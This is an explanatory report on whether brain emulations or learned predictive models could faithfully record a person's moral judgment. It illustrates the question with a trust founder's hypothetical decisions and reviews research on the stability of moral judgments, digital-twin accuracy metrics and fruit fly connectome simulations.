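# Brain emulations and learned predictive models as records of a person's moral judgment

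## What is being recorded, and the two ways of recording it

Brain emulations and learned predictive models are two kinds of computer model that could answer questions in place of a particular person. A brain emulation simulates the parts of the person's brain and how they interact. A learned predictive model learns patterns in data about the person, such as letters or interviews, and uses them to estimate what the person would say. Researchers already build predictive models of individuals, but they are still testing whether emulating a human brain is feasible. Either could serve as a record of someone's moral judgment, for use when the person can no longer be questioned.

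Suppose a woman founds a charitable trust and instructs its trustees to decide hard cases as she would have. Twenty years after her death, a laboratory applies for money. It has grown human brain tissue from donated cells and wants to keep damaging the tissue to study strokes, but the tissue reacts to damage somewhat as an injured animal does. Nobody raised such a question in the founder's lifetime. To work out what she would have decided, the trustees have her diaries, her letters, the minutes of many meetings, and her brain, which a clinic preserved.

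Hospitals face a version of this problem when a patient can no longer make decisions. The usual standard, substituted judgment, directs relatives or other surrogates to choose as the patient would have chosen. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that surrogates often guess wrong. It defends a proposal to help them with a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next) further trained on material by or about the patient.

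Some researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, would use records of this kind to settle what powerful AI systems should value. They start from the premise that nobody can write down their own values in full. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* supposes that the writer's preferences fit some utility function, a rule that assigns each possible world a number for how good it is, but that he does not know the rule. It therefore defines the value of a world as how good he would judge it to be after an idealized process of reflection. This approach, called indirect normativity, needs something to do the reflecting. In Christiano's early version, *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), a mathematical model of one human brain does this. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues more directly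 for copying people. It claims that a fast digital copy of a person is close to a proof that a more capable mind can share the aims of a less capable one, since most copies would care at least a little about their originals. The post presents this as a confident belief, without experimental support. Others would not give a human this role. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) wants AI systems that weigh moral arguments and revise their own priorities, and regards this as much better than locking in current values.

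### The judgment function

A list of the founder's opinions would be of little use to the trustees, because it would have no entry for brain tissue. They need the rule that produced her opinions and would have produced further ones. This rule is her judgment function, *J*. It takes everything she has experienced so far, *h*, and a question, *q*, and returns the probabilities of her possible answers. For example, *J*(*h*, *q*) might be 70% for refusing the laboratory, 20% for funding it with conditions and 10% for funding it unconditionally. The function returns probabilities because people do not always answer the same question in the same way, even when nothing important has happened in between.

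The input should be the whole history because a person's experiences can change her moral views. Suppose that at fifty the founder nursed a brother through a stroke, and afterwards thought differently about painful experiments. A rule that takes only the question would give the same answer at thirty and at seventy, so it could not fit her views both before and after the change. If the rule also takes her history, the same function can give a different answer as that history grows, and her change of mind becomes part of what the record has to capture.

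A summary of the person's history (a retired nurse, religious, widowed, fond of animals) may leave out something important. Somebody has to choose what goes into it, and what matters depends on the question, so nobody knows which events in her life will matter for questions that haven't been foreseen. Bodily experience also belongs in the history. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog essay critical of Christiano's proposal, discusses hunger. A hungry person is less charitable and thinks less clearly, which is a reason to leave hunger out of a model of someone's moral thinking. But having been hungry also helps a person feel for others who are, which is a reason to keep it, so deciding whether to include hunger is a moral choice even though it looks like a technical one.

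The definition has two consequences. First, the question "What would she say?" is incomplete until someone specifies the history at which to ask it. In medicine, the substituted judgment standard uses the time when the patient was last able to decide. The choice matters because, as Earp and colleagues note, a patient who recovers may not give the answer that he or she would have given before falling ill. Second, *Alignment as uploading with more steps* predicts that a copy made once will drift away from its original over time. This could happen even if the copying was faultless, because two minds with the same judgment function will disagree once their histories differ enough, just as the founder at seventy disagreed with the founder at thirty.

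Recording the founder's judgment function also avoids locking in her current values. A record of only her last opinions would lock them in, but her judgment function includes how she would have responded to arguments she never heard.

### Simulated brain parts or patterns in data

An emulation produces answers by simulating the parts of a particular brain. Its builders measure which neurons the brain has, how they connect, and how strongly each affects the next, then write a program that simulates the parts they measured. To ask the emulation about the laboratory's request, they convert the words into the signals that eyes or ears would have sent, let the simulated neurons act on one another, and translate the resulting activity into speech.

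A learned predictive model, called a predictor from here on, gets its answers from patterns in data, so no one needs to examine the founder's brain. Its builders typically start with a language model that has already learned a great deal about people in general. They then either train it further on the founder's papers or put the papers before the question in the model's input. The predictor outputs a probability for each possible answer.

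Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, make a similar distinction. They call a model an "emulation" if it matches a system's outputs by implementing the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail, and a "simulation" if it matches the outputs without necessarily doing so. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary, which may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make one up, whereas a true emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there is none. They reason that a diary contains far less information than is needed to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. This is a good reason to distrust a model built from a diary, but its implications for a model built from a thousand times as much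 data are less clear. The example is also an illustration rather than an experiment.

Both definitions describe only how the record is made. For example, one engineer might trace a pocket calculator's circuits and reproduce them in software, while another might train a neural network on ten million sums that the calculator has done. The trained network may add digit by digit and carry, as the circuits do, or it may reach the same totals another way. Knowing that it was trained on sums is not enough to tell which. Somebody has to inspect the network or prove that only one method could have worked. Similarly, the builders of a predictor of the founder put no model of her brain into it, but that does not rule out training having produced one.

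A system can qualify as an emulation and still be a poor copy. Zanichelli and colleagues set minimum requirements for calling something an emulation, and treat its faithfulness to the biological original as a separate quantity to be measured. An emulation with badly estimated connection strengths could give the trustees worse advice than a predictor built from the founder's letters.

Some approaches mix the two. *WBE and DRL*, an essay whose title abbreviates "whole brain emulation" and "deep reinforcement learning", calls the choice between learning from scratch and scanning a whole brain a false dichotomy, because one can train a network on recordings of brain activity. The approach it describes aims to capture what human brains have in common, not to copy any particular brain. By this report's definitions, such a network is a predictor with an unusual source of data if its job is to output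 a person's likely answers.

### How to score a record

Fidelity is how closely a record's answers match those the person would give, whether or not those answers are morally right. If the founder was callous towards strangers, a faithful record will give callous answers about them, and a record that gave kinder answers would be a worse record.

A question is off-distribution for a record when it is unlike the cases from which the record was built or on which its builders tested it. The laboratory's request is off-distribution for a predictor built from papers that contain nothing like it. The request may also be off-distribution for an emulation if the builders compared the emulation only with recordings of the founder doing everyday things. Zanichelli and colleagues propose several scales for rating brain models. The highest level on one scale is out-of-distribution behavior, above full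 coverage of familiar cases. Another scale rates how long a model can keep learning, from seconds to years. A record of a judgment function needs to do well on both scales.

Researchers usually measure fidelity by counting how often a model's answer matches the person's. Because people don't always repeat their own answers, this count should be compared with retest agreement, which is how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again later. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) describes a public dataset that can be used to measure retest agreement. In it, 2,058 Americans took part in four rounds of questions, and the last round repeated 17 tasks from the earlier ones. Sixteen were classic tests of biased reasoning and the other was a study of prices, so the agreement found there may not hold for moral questions.

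Normalized accuracy is a model's accuracy divided by the person's retest agreement. If a model is right on 72% of questions about the founder, and she repeated 80% of her own answers when retested, its normalized accuracy is 0.72 / 0.80 = 90%. These numbers are invented but realistic, since *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites an accuracy of 71.7%, about 87.7% of the retest benchmark, for models of the people in that same dataset.

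Normalized accuracy can exceed 100%, so a score of 90% does not mean that a model is nine tenths of the way to a perfect copy. Suppose that every question has two possible answers, that the founder gives her favored one with probability *p* each time, and that her separate answers are independent. She then agrees with herself with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which equals 0.80 when *p* is about 0.89. A perfect copy of her judgment function, wavering exactly as she did, would match her 80% of the time and have a normalized accuracy of 100%. A model that always gave her favored answer would leave out her wavering, yet it would match her 89% of the time and score about 111%.

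A more serious problem for the trustees is that the figure is an average. Suppose the test has 1,000 questions, 980 of familiar kinds and 20 as strange as the one about the tissue. A model that gets 720 of the familiar questions right and all the strange ones wrong has an accuracy of 72% and a normalized accuracy of 90%. A model that gets 706 of the familiar questions and 14 of the strange ones right has the same score. The trustees would want the second model but couldn't identify it from the score. If the test contained no strange questions, which is more likely, the score would not limit how badly a model could do on them.

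Partial credit can also hide failures. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which compares people with models of them in 19 studies, defines accuracy as one minus the average gap between the person's and the model's answers divided by the range of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the model answers 6, the score is 0.833. If 1 means "clearly wrong" and 7 means "clearly permissible", a founder who answers 3 and a model that answers 5 give opposite verdicts, but the score is still 0.667. A model that answered 4 for everybody would score at least 0.5, and much higher in any group with moderate views, although it could not tell one person from another. The study therefore also reports the correlation between human and model answers across participants, which reflects how well the models capture differences between people.

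We have no answer from the founder to compare with a prediction on the question that matters. Earp and colleagues concede that the same problem arises with patients. Often no record settles what the patient wanted, and nobody can confirm the prediction with a patient who has lost capacity or died. They propose testing the method on people who can still answer, using carefully described hypothetical cases. Such tests measure how well a way of making records works in general. We would still have to infer that it works for this founder and this question, and that inference is only as good as the resemblance between the test cases and the new one.

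### Staying faithful, and being the same inside

The trustees need to know which record would stay faithful on a question unlike any the founder had answered. A person meets a new question with the same brain that dealt with the old ones, so a simulation of that brain should also answer the new question as the person would. Nothing in the way the predictor is built supports the same argument for it. But the argument assumes a good simulation, and how good the simulation has to be is an empirical question.

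Perfect fidelity might erase the difference between the two records. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* calls it plausible that a model able to predict a person's preferences across a wide enough variety of tasks would have to run a full emulation of that person, even if it could ignore details such as how she bends her wrist when flossing. This has to be a claim about what the trained model computes, because training cannot give a predictor a different origin. Zanichelli and colleagues, by contrast, define "simulation" in a way that allows matching outputs without matching causes, but the definition does not show that such a simulation could match a person on every question.

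Resolving one of the two issues may not resolve the other. Perhaps a perfect predictor would have to contain an emulation, but nobody can build a predictor that comes near perfection. The trustees would then gain nothing from the theorem. Or a perfect predictor might work in a way wholly unlike a brain, and the trustees would have no reason to mind, because they only want the founder's verdict.

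## What makes a moral question new to a person, and what a faithful answer would be

Most questions that reach the trustees will be new only in trivial ways. If the founder paid for one children's ward, a request to pay for a second differs only in details such as names and dates, and the trustees can answer it without a record of her judgment. Other questions are new in ways that matter, and what is new about them determines what a record must contain for the trustees to answer them.

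### Four kinds of novelty

Sometimes only the facts are new. Suppose the founder always refused to pay for experiments that hurt animals, and it never occurred to her that crabs might feel pain. After her death, biologists find good evidence that they do, and a laboratory asks for money to study injured crabs. Her principle covers the case once someone supplies the fact. A record therefore needs to include the principle, with roughly the right scope, and a way to take in facts discovered after her death. A predictor built on a recent language model may already have the facts from its general training. An emulation would know only what she knew, so someone would have to explain the evidence to it, and it would need her standards for deciding which experts to believe.

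A question can also force a choice between two principles that never conflicted in the person's life. Suppose the founder kept every promise she made to hospitals and never paid for anything that endangered patients. Then a hospital she promised to support for ten years adopts a treatment that turns out to be dangerous. Her past decisions all honored both principles, so none of them shows which one she would have given up. A record therefore needs to capture how much each principle mattered to her.

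Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, use a standard model of such weighing, applied to the choice of which of two patients, A and B, should receive a kidney:

ln [P(A) / P(B)] = Σ β_F (A_F − B_F)

P(A) is the probability that the person chooses patient A, A_F is A's value on a feature F, such as the number of dependent children, and β_F is the weight the person gives that feature. If the weighted differences between the two patients add up to 2, the person chooses A about 88% of the time. If they cancel out, the person is equally likely to choose either patient. A small error in the weights hardly matters when the total is far from zero, but it can reverse the predicted answer when the total is near zero. Considerations that favor different patients bring the total closer to zero.

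Weights don't help with a question that contains a concept the person never had. Suppose engineers can run a thousand identical copies of one mind, and all the copies are in the same pain. Should a trust that exists to relieve suffering count one sufferer or a thousand? The trust's founder counted patients by counting people in beds. In every case she met, the number of bodies was also the number of minds and separate streams of experience, so she never had to decide which she was counting. To answer as she would, a record has to extend her concept as she would have. It matters, for instance, whether the copies would have reminded her of identical twins or of one song playing on a thousand radios. Her decisions about ordinary patients provide little evidence about this.

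Other questions are new to a person because she never had enough time to think them through. One example is whether the trust should spend its money now or invest it for people who will live in three hundred years. The founder might have needed several years of reading and argument to reach a view worth following. Her first reaction would be *J*(*h*, *q*), but the trustees want *J*(*h*′, *q*), where *h*′ is her history with those years of study added. The record therefore has to go through the study too and change as she would have, and small errors may accumulate along the way.

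How a question is classified can depend on the person, as with the laboratory's request. The founder might have thought of the brain tissue as a sort of injured animal, in which case only the facts are new, or as neither a patient nor an animal, in which case she would have needed a new concept.

### How steady moral judgments are

In one sense there is always a fact about what the founder would say, because her judgment function assigns a probability to every answer. The trustees also hope that one answer has most of the probability, and that the probabilities don't depend on minor details, such as which question she answered just before. Psychologists have tested for both properties, though mostly with familiar kinds of dilemma.

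In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six dilemmas in which someone could cause one death to save five lives. Participants rated each act from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"), then rated the same acts again six to eight days later. About half of the ratings changed. Many changes were small, but 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. Those ratings moved by 3.6 points on average, which is too far to dismiss as hesitation around the middle of the scale. Another 11% moved onto or off the neutral midpoint, and the remaining three quarters stayed on the same side or at the midpoint.

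Instability would be less troubling if people had thought again and found better reasons. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong therefore called the participants back for a third round, which 241 completed properly. Someone who has changed her mind for a reason should usually stick to the new view, but a verdict that had reversed between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of reversing again. People who reported changing their minds after thought or discussion accounted for only about a fifth of the reversals. These self-reports are weak evidence because people don't always know why their judgments change, but the repeated reversals suggest that participants were wavering more than learning.

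The wavering seems to depend more on how the considerations balance than on how unusual the dilemma is. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (2020) reports that judgments about unusual dilemmas, which were designed to be hard, are about as stable as answers to two questionnaires of general moral statements. Keswani and colleagues asked people to choose between kidney patients in three to five sessions, repeating six of the comparisons in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to a repeated comparison departed from the person's usual choice between 6% and 20% of the time. Answers were steadiest when nearly every feature favored the same patient, and less steady when the features conflicted, as the weighing model predicts. This suggests that people will often waver when two of their principles conflict for the first time.

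The same study shows how hard it is to say which answers a record should match. Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, in which case a record of their moral judgment should match their earlier answers, or working out what they cared about, in which case it should match the later ones. Keswani and colleagues point out that a list of choices is not enough to tell which happened. Models trained on a person's own choices also had an error rate up to 16 percentage points higher for participants whose answers and apparent weights both varied than for those who were steady in both.

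### Order, wording and false memories

Someone who wavers at random still has definite probabilities. The trustees face a harder case when a person's probabilities shift with circumstances that she herself would call irrelevant. The order in which moral cases appear can be one such circumstance. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that it affected professional philosophers about as much as it affected other people.

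They then looked for a level of expertise at which the effect would disappear. For *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they questioned 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one case, "Switch", someone diverts a runaway boxcar from five people onto a track where it kills one. In another, "Push", someone stops the boxcar by pushing a hiker in front of it. Participants rated acts from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral. Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it followed Push or a similar case, so the order moved the average from slightly good to slightly bad. Order also affected whether people saw a moral difference between the cases. When Switch came first, 24% rated the two equally, compared with 45% when Push came first.

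The philosophers showed effects about as large as everyone else's. Those who said they already had stable opinions on these cases did no better, and neither did specialists in ethics. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also told half the participants to think about other ways of describing each case, and made them wait fifteen seconds before answering. This roughly doubled the time people took but did not reduce the effects. However, it is a weak test of reflection and does not show what a month of study would do.

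Wording had a still larger influence. Participants chose between a program that would certainly save some of the people in danger and a gamble that might save all of them or none. Among the philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the description gave the number who would die, and 32% chose it when an equivalent description gave the number who would be saved. A possible defense is that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe program more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that the effect should then have been smaller among experts, who know that the numbers are meant to be exact, but it was not.

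General principles may be more stable than verdicts on cases. In the 2012 study, the order of the cases also changed how many philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect of pursuing it. This result was not reproduced in the follow-up, where 59% accepted the doctrine after one order and 62% after the other. But the choice of cases still shifted the philosophers' views on a different principle, about harming people face to face.

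What people believe they said earlier can also affect which moral view they defend. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with twelve moral statements, then to read some of their answers aloud and explain them. In between, the experimenters used a concealed paper slip to reverse the meaning of two statements, leaving the ratings unchanged. For example, someone who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of email should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. Participants noticed or later reported a problem in just under half of the altered answers, and 69% of participants missed at least one of the two. Three raters who did not know the original positions judged unanimously that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original position at least once.

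This result, which psychologists call choice blindness, has several possible explanations. The participants may have had no real opinions on these subjects, although the statements dealt with prominent Swedish debates and people missed almost a third of the reversals even when they had chosen the most extreme rating. The ratings may not have captured what participants really thought, though they then argued fluently for the opposite view. Hall and colleagues favor a third explanation, that moral attitudes are flexible and that people partly construct them by arguing. The experiment also gave participants a strong reason to trust a false memory, since the form in front of them had their own marks on it. It therefore shows how people respond to misleading evidence about themselves, but it doesn't show that their attitudes would drift without such evidence.

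In practice, a record's answer may depend on the history *h*. If the trustees wrongly tell an emulation that the founder once approved a similar project, they may change its answer, and the change may last. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports that false beliefs about one's earlier attitudes, together with invented reasons for those attitudes, can have lasting effects on political views.

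### The case for a spread of answers

These experiments changed small things for a few minutes or days, but the influences on a person's moral views over a lifetime are much larger. People learn which opinions their friends admire and which would lose them a job or a marriage, and many find arguments for the views their group already rewards. Some groups treat further reflection as disloyal, so members learn to stop asking certain questions. Two people who start with the same basic principles could end up with very different views after ten years in different company.

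The order in which the founder considers things may matter for similar reasons. If she first read neuroscientists who thought that the tissue could suffer, she might then read about animal pain and come to see stroke research as another case of cruelty. If she first met families of stroke patients, she might read about failed treatments instead. Each conclusion would affect what she read next and how convincing she found it. Both paths would involve honest study, but they might lead her to opposite answers.

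There is little direct evidence for this kind of path dependence. In *Stability and Shift in Repeated Moral Judgments*, Faiciuc (2025) asked 179 people whether to sacrifice one person on a bridge to save others, as the number of lives at stake rose step by step and then fell. Most people answered consistently, but 24.6% either switched at some threshold or showed hysteresis, meaning their answer at a given number depended on whether the number was rising or falling. Only hysteresis is path dependence, since someone who would sacrifice one person to save a hundred but not to save five can give the same answers in either direction. The share of people who showed path dependence is therefore probably below a quarter, though a few minutes with one dilemma could easily understate the effect of years of reading.

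If the argument is right, the trustees should not ask for the answer that the founder would have reached. They should state the conditions under which she is to consider the question (how long she has, whom she talks to, what she reads and in what order) and ask how her answers would be distributed across them. Writing *c* for one such course of reflection, *w*(*c*) for the importance that the trustees give it, and *h* + *c* for the history that results, the probability of an answer *a* is:

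P(*a*) = Σ *w*(*c*) · *J*(*h* + *c*, *q*)(*a*)

Suppose the founder would refuse the laboratory with probability 80% if she started with the neuroscientists and 30% if she started with the families. If the trustees give equal weight to both, the overall probability of refusal is 55%. They should look at the two figures as well as the average, because a founder who had a 55% chance of refusing whatever she read would produce the same average. More reading would not help with that founder, whereas the first founder's answer depends heavily on where she starts.

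Someone still has to choose the conditions under which the founder would answer, and that choice is partly moral. Nearly everyone would exclude answers she gave while drunk or under threat. It is less clear whether her conversations should include old friends, who know her well but would also disapprove of certain answers. One alternative is to identify the basic standards she relied on when she reasoned, and work out what follows from them without the influence of friends or fatigue. This requires a theory of which influences are distortions, and it aims at what she ought to have concluded by her own standards. That may be a better goal than fidelity, but a record could predict her actual answers perfectly without providing those conclusions.

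### The reply that some judgments are definite

People almost never change their minds about some moral choices, though, so a record can have a definite target there. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, which recruited 82 people, participants made their usual choice at least 99% of the time in three comparisons designed to be uncontroversial, and 86% to 88% of the time in three controversial ones. A person at 86% has a clear leaning, but if she decided afresh on each occasion, two of her answers picked at random would agree only about 76% of the time.

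Order effects also leave some verdicts largely unchanged. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, the average rating for Push moved only from 5.5 to 5.2 when it came second, still well on the bad side of neutral. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong mention, as another sign of stability, that 46% of their participants never reversed a verdict on any of the six dilemmas. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because if every participant had been equally likely to reverse on a given dilemma, about 41% would have had no reversals by chance.

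The trustees would learn little about the founder in particular from her steadiest judgments. In the uncontroversial kidney comparisons, at least 99% of all participants' choices went to the same patient, so a model of people in general would predict the founder's choice without any of her papers. A record of her in particular is useful where people disagree and she would have held firm. Individual scores on the controversial comparisons varied widely, so some people probably hold firm on questions that divide others. But participants were answering repeated questions about a familiar kind of case over two weeks. Nobody has comparable figures for questions that require a new concept or years of study, where there is most reason to expect answers to vary.

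How definite an answer must be depends on what the trustees will do with it. A leaning of 86% might be enough to settle a small grant that they can withdraw next year, but it would be a poor basis for an irreversible decision.

### When the question is strange to the person too

A question can be off-distribution for a person as well as for a record of her. The founder developed her moral judgment through her upbringing, her work and the arguments she took part in, none of which involved a mind with a thousand copies. Habits of thought that served her well with patients and animals might produce nonsense when applied to such a mind. A perfect emulation has the same judgment function, so the question would be just as unfamiliar to it. The emulation would still be faithful, because it would make exactly the mistakes she would.

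Suppose she would say that hurting a thousand copies is a thousand times as bad as hurting one, because each of them feels it. If asked the next day about creating a thousand happy copies, she would say that this does no more good than creating one, because they are all the same person. She might have a principle that reconciles these answers, or she might be confused. If she is confused, a faithful record gives both answers. A predictor that changed them to fit a consistent theory might advise the trustees better, but it would be a less faithful record of her. Similarly, if a philosopher's answers change when a choice is described in terms of deaths rather than lives saved, the answers given by a faithful record would change too.

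A faithful record also reproduces the founder's doubts. She might have said that she didn't know, that the question made no sense to her, or that she wanted a year to read about it. In those cases, trustees who accept only "yes" or "no" force the record to give a verdict that she would have declined to give. To avoid mistaking a confused answer for a settled one, they can ask the record the same question in several wordings and after different preceding questions. If the answers stay the same, that is some evidence of a settled view. If they vary and the record is a good one, the founder probably had no settled view.

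## Mechanistic brain emulation: what carries over to new questions and what can fail

An emulation's quality as a record depends on how accurately its builders measured the founder's brain and how well they guessed whatever they couldn't measure. Nobody has yet emulated the brain of a human or even a mouse, so most of the evidence comes from simulations of much smaller brains, especially the fruit fly's.

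### From preserved tissue to a running model

The builders first preserve the brain's structure with chemical fixatives, then cut the tissue into slices tens of nanometers thick and photograph the slices under an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the junctions (synapses) through which they signal to one another.

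Zanichelli and colleagues report that complete connectomes exist only for small animals, such as the adult fruit fly and the worm *C. elegans*. The largest dense reconstruction of mouse brain is a cubic millimeter of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the whole brain. It contains roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimeter, or 0.00007% of a human brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its 16,000 or so neurons. Images of an entire human brain would take up at least 2 zettabytes, or two billion terabytes.

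The cost of mapping neurons and their connections is falling quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron, compared with about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Even at $100 each, the 86 billion or so neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* predicts further savings from better tracing software and from expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that cheaper light microscopes can trace its neurons. It suggests that researchers could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, whereas a 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust estimated more than $7 billion and up to 17 years. The essay predicts a human emulation within a few decades, but acknowledges that the methods may be hard to scale up that far.

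A connectome is a wiring diagram that gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not the exact strength and delay of each synapse or the electrical properties of each neuron (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). Builders of an emulation have to infer these, either from experiments on other brains or by adjusting the model until its activity matches recordings. Expansion microscopy may also help, because the swollen tissue can keep chemical labels that identify types of synapse.

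Recordings require a living brain, and they are far less complete than the maps. Zanichelli and colleagues found no case of researchers recording more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. The best coverage is about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain, at speeds usually too slow to follow individual spikes, the brief electrical pulses with which neurons signal. In mice, the best coverage is about a million neurons, or 1% of the brain. None of the founder's neurons were recorded, and the clinic preserved her brain after she died, so anything that can be learned only from living neurons has to come from other people's neurons or from records of what she said and did.

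The builders then write the simulation, connect its inputs and outputs, and run it. Processing speed is no longer the main obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a single modern chip is fast enough to simulate a mouse brain built from simplified neurons, although the simulation would need several times as much memory as the chip has. Some teams have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain on large computer clusters, but these were tests of the hardware and did not reproduce any particular person's brain.

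### The argument for trusting mechanisms

An emulation should cope with new questions because the founder would have used the same eyes, ears, neurons and synapses to answer them as she used for old ones. This requires the simulation to get each of these parts right over the whole range in which it operates, but the builders don't need an example of her answering anything similar. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a 2026 essay, compares this to emulating a Nintendo 64 on a laptop. The emulator recreates how the console's hardware works, so games behave as they did on the console.

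The argument is attractive because a question that is new to a person can still produce kinds of signals that each part of her brain has processed before. The founder's neurons that respond to the shapes of letters had done so millions of times, and a synapse deeper in her brain received much the same kinds of signals whether she was thinking about tissue or an everyday topic.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built a simulation that shows how far this reasoning can go. Their model has about 127,400 fruit fly neurons. Each has a voltage that drifts back towards −52 millivolts when nothing disturbs it. Signals from other neurons push the voltage up or down, and if it reaches −45 millivolts the neuron fires a spike and resets. The weight *w* of the connection from one neuron to another is:

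*w* = *s* × *n* × 0.275 mV

Here *n* is the number of synapses, taken from the connectome. Software predicts whether the sending neuron excites others (*s* = +1) or inhibits them (*s* = −1). A connection with 20 excitatory synapses therefore has a weight of 5.5 millivolts. The team took the model's other settings from earlier studies, so 0.275 was the only number they had to choose.

When Shiu and colleagues activated this model's sugar-sensing neurons, the signal spread to a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, as it does in a living fly. Nobody had trained the model to behave like a fly. When they shuffled the connection weights at random, the motor neuron responded in only 1 of 100 runs, so the real wiring mattered. The model also predicted that a group of taste neurons would suppress feeding unless the sugar was strong, even though earlier work had linked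 these neurons to attraction to salt. Experiments on living flies confirmed both parts of the prediction.

Of the 164 predictions the team could test, 91% were correct. But 106 of the 164 came from a screen in which activating a type of neuron rarely moved the proboscis. The model was right about 101 of those 106 (95%), while a rule that always predicted "no movement" would have been right about 92 (87%). The model was right about 84% of the other 58 predictions.

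These tests also compared the model with flies in general, so they did not show whether one fly's wiring could predict how that fly differs from others. Mineault notes that connectomes look similar from fly to fly and that wiring drives much of what flies do, whereas learning shapes much more of the mammalian cortex. The trustees need predictions about an individual, which the fly tests did not assess, because they want to know how the founder would have differed from other thoughtful people.

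### Getting the question in and the answer out

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected this brain model to a simulated fly body. A video showed the fly walking towards food, stopping to groom itself and then eating. The company's chief executive announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly."

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a virtual fly that uses only a few descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the body. A living fly has over 1,000. The company's staff set by hand how strongly these few neurons affected movements such as turning. Separate controllers, already trained to imitate real flies, then controlled the leg movements. The company says its results don't prove that structure alone is enough to recover everything a fly does.

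Critics objected that the body produced most of the behavior. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a script with three rules (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that a body with built-in walking routines can turn even random signals into steps. The foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, wants builders to compare a model's internal activity with that of a real brain.

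A later experiment supports the critics. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Tuthill and three co-authors connected a worm's connectome to a fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between the two. The creature walked very much like a fly, even though worms have no legs. Realistic behavior is therefore weak evidence that the brain model behind it is right. Mineault found a similar problem in the demonstrations that followed the release of MaleCNS, a new connectome that includes the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. In one, a virtual fly appeared to play the rhythm game Beat Saber, but its creator said it had been overtrained on one track and couldn't play others.

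An emulation of the founder could mislead the trustees in the same way when it speaks. Suppose its builders can't get clear speech from the simulated muscles, so they train a language model to turn the brain activity into sentences. Language models are trained on a great deal of moral argument, so this one might produce a thoughtful verdict from noise. The trustees could check by adapting Shiu and colleagues' test: scramble the emulation's connection weights and ask the question again. If the new answer was just as thoughtful, it probably came from the language model.

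### Mechanisms that the tests leave idle

People answer new questions with the brains they already have, but a new question may engage mechanisms that an emulation's builders left out. Some of the fly model's mistakes show how this can happen. In the model, every neuron is silent until something activates it, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. In living flies, activating an inhibitory type of neuron called Phantom makes the proboscis extend. Shiu and colleagues suspect that Phantom quiets another inhibitory neuron that normally holds the response back. The model cannot reproduce this because its version of the second neuron is already silent.

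The model was also wrong about a type of neuron called Usnea, perhaps because these neurons communicate through neuropeptides, chemical signals that can act far beyond a single synapse and that the model doesn't include. A more accurate count of synapses would not have corrected either mistake.

It is unclear how much these omissions matter in a larger brain. In the comments on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, one reader argues that brains should tolerate imperfect copying, since artificial neural networks keep working after engineers delete some connections or round off their numbers. A second reader replies that rounding errors are mostly independent and tend to cancel out, whereas a missing chemical pathway distorts the whole brain in the same way. For example, the second reader estimates that about a microgram of LSD in the brain is enough to change a person's state dramatically.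 The first reader answers that an error this large would show up even in a small sample of neurons in a dish.

This answer works for errors that are always present, but it is less reassuring about a pathway that is inactive during the tests and active later. Suppose the builders test the founder's emulation by chatting with it about her garden and her old colleagues, and its answers are perfect. They may not have noticed that it lacks the chemical changes that distress would have caused in her. The missing pathway first matters when the trustees describe tissue that reacts to damage like an injured animal.

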